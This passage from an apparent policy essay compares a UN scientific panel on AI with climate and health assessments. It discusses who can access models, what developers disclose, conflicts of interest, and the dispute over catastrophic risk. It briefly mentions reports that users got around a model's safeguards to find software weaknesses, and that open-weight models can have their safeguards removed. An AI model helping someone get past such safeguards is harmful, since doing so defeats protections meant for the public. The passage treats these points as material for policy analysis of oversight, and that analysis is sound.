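Agarwal and Narain could challenge the World Resources Institute because it had published its figures, but the GBD's critics lacked the data they needed. AI evaluators usually have the same problem. The UN panel reports that government experts mainly see the test results companies choose to share, and that companies largely design the tests of their own models.

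The most important evidence about AI risk may concern models that only their developers can use. Leading developers have begun to restrict access to models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves, without outside verification. An assessment that relies on published research could therefore miss the most capable systems. Climate records can also be inaccessible, but they rarely belong to the organisation whose conduct the assessment examines.

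Governments can also cut off access to models that are already public, which makes that access fragile, as free access to journals proved to be. In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. The order followed a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards to find software weaknesses, which Anthropic disputed. An analyst in Dhaka testing Fable 5 would have had to stop. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that OpenAI also limited its latest model to approved partners at the US government's request.

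Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do not carry this risk, because the developer cannot take them back. Outsiders can also examine the internal workings of these models. But results for an open-weight model may not apply to a company's best private model.

Companies have less control over evidence of harm than over evidence of what their models can do. Hospital staff know when a translation tool has endangered a patient, and a bank in Kampala can record scams. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public databases of AI incidents. Analysts in poorer countries can probably contribute more by documenting such harms than by trying to measure the capabilities of private models. To check the companies' own tests, these analysts would need legal rights of access or an independent evaluator like those in medicine and aviation.

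Domestic computing centres would help only partly. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a local firm may still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. A country could therefore have more computing capacity and still be unable to inspect the systems it uses.

### Disclosure of models and methods

Disclosure works only if it gives outsiders enough to check the claims. The GBD's reporting checklist improved transparency but did not enable outsiders to reproduce the study's results. An AI company could likewise publish a long safety document while withholding the model, the test questions or the failed runs.

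Full disclosure of AI models and tests has dangers that publishing death estimates does not. If a company releases a model's parameters, other people can remove its safeguards, and the company can do almost nothing to stop misuse. If evaluators publish their test questions, later models may learn the answers. Giving trusted evaluators private access would reduce both risks. But if they are all in Washington or London, other governments would have to take their word for the results.

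These dangers hardly apply to how the UN panel works. It could publish drafts, reviewers' comments and a confidence rating for each finding, as the IPCC does. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises companies for testing themselves but relies heavily on companies' scores and related evidence for its claims about capabilities. This reliance may be unavoidable, but the panel could mark which findings rest on such evidence.

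It could also publish members' interests. According to the FAQ, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling such declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable database, WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. Publication makes more sense for AI than the IPCC's approach, because industry funds so much of the research.

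### Annual reports on a fast-moving subject

The IPCC's cycle would be far too slow for assessing AI capabilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. One study cited in the preliminary report found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Both AI assessments therefore report roughly once a year.

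Faster assessments leave less time for outside review. The UN panel described its preliminary report as a basis for consulting external experts, which meant that much of the consultation would follow publication. Oweke notes that the short thematic briefs the panel can issue between annual reports receive less scientific scrutiny. Faster work also favours people who already have staff and good English. Developing countries raised a similar objection to an accelerated timetable for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report (AR7).

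But not all the evidence changes so quickly. Recent studies find that the gap in AI performance between dominant and under-represented languages is not narrowing, and labour markets usually change more slowly than test scores. The panel could cover capabilities in frequent briefs and give slower subjects a longer review, with time to search for work in other languages. The panel published its executive summary in the UN's six official languages but the full preliminary report only in English and French, so officials who read only Spanish or Arabic cannot check the evidence behind the summary.

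Frequent revisions to the Global Burden of Disease study meant that its users could not always tell whether health had changed or only the method. AI risk assessments have the same problem because evaluators often replace tests once models score too highly on them. Giving the same model both the old and new tests would help readers compare results between years.

### Long training programmes and company jobs

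Health training programmes such as CARTA took many years to produce results. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept growing at the same rate for four years, it would increase at least a hundredfold. A student who trained only to test today's models would graduate with outdated skills.

This is a reason to change what programmes teach, but not to abandon them. Statistics, mathematics, experimental design and knowledge of local medicine or banking should remain useful. The UN panel suggests joint doctorates, regional residencies, and temporary postings that give regulators technical experience. Short postings could supply some skills before the next annual report, while doctorates would prepare people to lead institutions later.

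The success of health programmes also depended on whether graduates could find research posts, and the same will probably be true of AI programmes. Companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so many of the best-equipped jobs are in industry. High salaries may draw AI researchers away more strongly than they drew epidemiologists, but no study seems to have tracked AI evaluators from poorer countries as health researchers tracked fellows. All six of the UN panel's Southern members with main posts in Europe or North America work at universities, not companies. However, the selectors wanted independent scientists, so the panel is a poor sample of researchers who left the South.

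A company job can also keep someone in the region, as Abebe Tadesse's job at Microsoft's laboratory in Kenya does. That may build local skills, but it does not give the Kenyan government an independent adviser. Publicly funded safety institutes would provide posts for independent advisers, although one country's institute might be too small to survive a budget cut. Several countries could share an institute, which would also let them split the cost of computing power.

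### Risks that begin in a few countries

If companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, the most urgent task may be to persuade those companies and their governments. On this view, a technically strong report by a few people with access to the models could do more good than a representative one. The argument is a serious one when the goal is to prevent accidents or loss of control during development, because a wider author list cannot make a company delay a release.

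In both climate change and AI, harm can occur far from its source. A few countries produced a large share of past emissions, but people elsewhere suffer much of the damage. Experts from the Global South had reason to challenge how global reports assigned blame or valued lives. Researchers found 82 deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Election officials in those countries need evidence about local media and languages, wherever the software was made.

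The sources of risk are also spreading. Anyone with the necessary skills can adapt an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Even a government that cannot build a model influences the outcome when it decides whether to use the foreign AI it buys in hospitals or courts. A wide range of authors is therefore more useful for assessing the harms of AI in use than for measuring what an unreleased model can do.

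### Disagreement about the basic risk

AI experts disagree about whether an assessment should focus on possible catastrophe or on harms that are already happening. When the preliminary report came out, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that such warnings are free advertising for the industry and distract from the people who design the systems. Tucker and colleagues also think the preliminary report gives catastrophic risk too much prominence, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

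This dispute is partly about values, as the argument over carbon sinks was. Two people could agree on the chance of a disaster and still disagree about whether studying it should come before studying discrimination in lending. The dispute is also partly factual. The panel says AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Better access to companies' tests could narrow the factual disagreement, but it would not settle which harms deserve the most attention.

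The panel is mandated to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its preliminary report instead presents a "broad consensus" and says that members need not endorse every point, but doesn't identify who disagreed about what. Ressa told reporters that members' differences were evident but that they found a shared language in the science, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The IPCC's rule that authors must record views they cannot reconcile would be even more useful in AI, where an agreed sentence could hide a dispute about the central risk.

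Geographical balance may not produce a balance of opinion, since experts from different countries can hold the same view of catastrophic risk. IPCC selectors have to seek a range of scientific views, whereas the UN's published criteria for the AI panel cover expertise, discipline, gender and geography but not views on risk. The panel could ask each member in confidence how likely several specific outcomes are, then publish the range of answers. If it grouped the answers by discipline, region and type of employer, readers could see which kinds of diversity affected the panel's judgement. The panel has only 40 members, so the groups would have to be large enough to protect anonymity.
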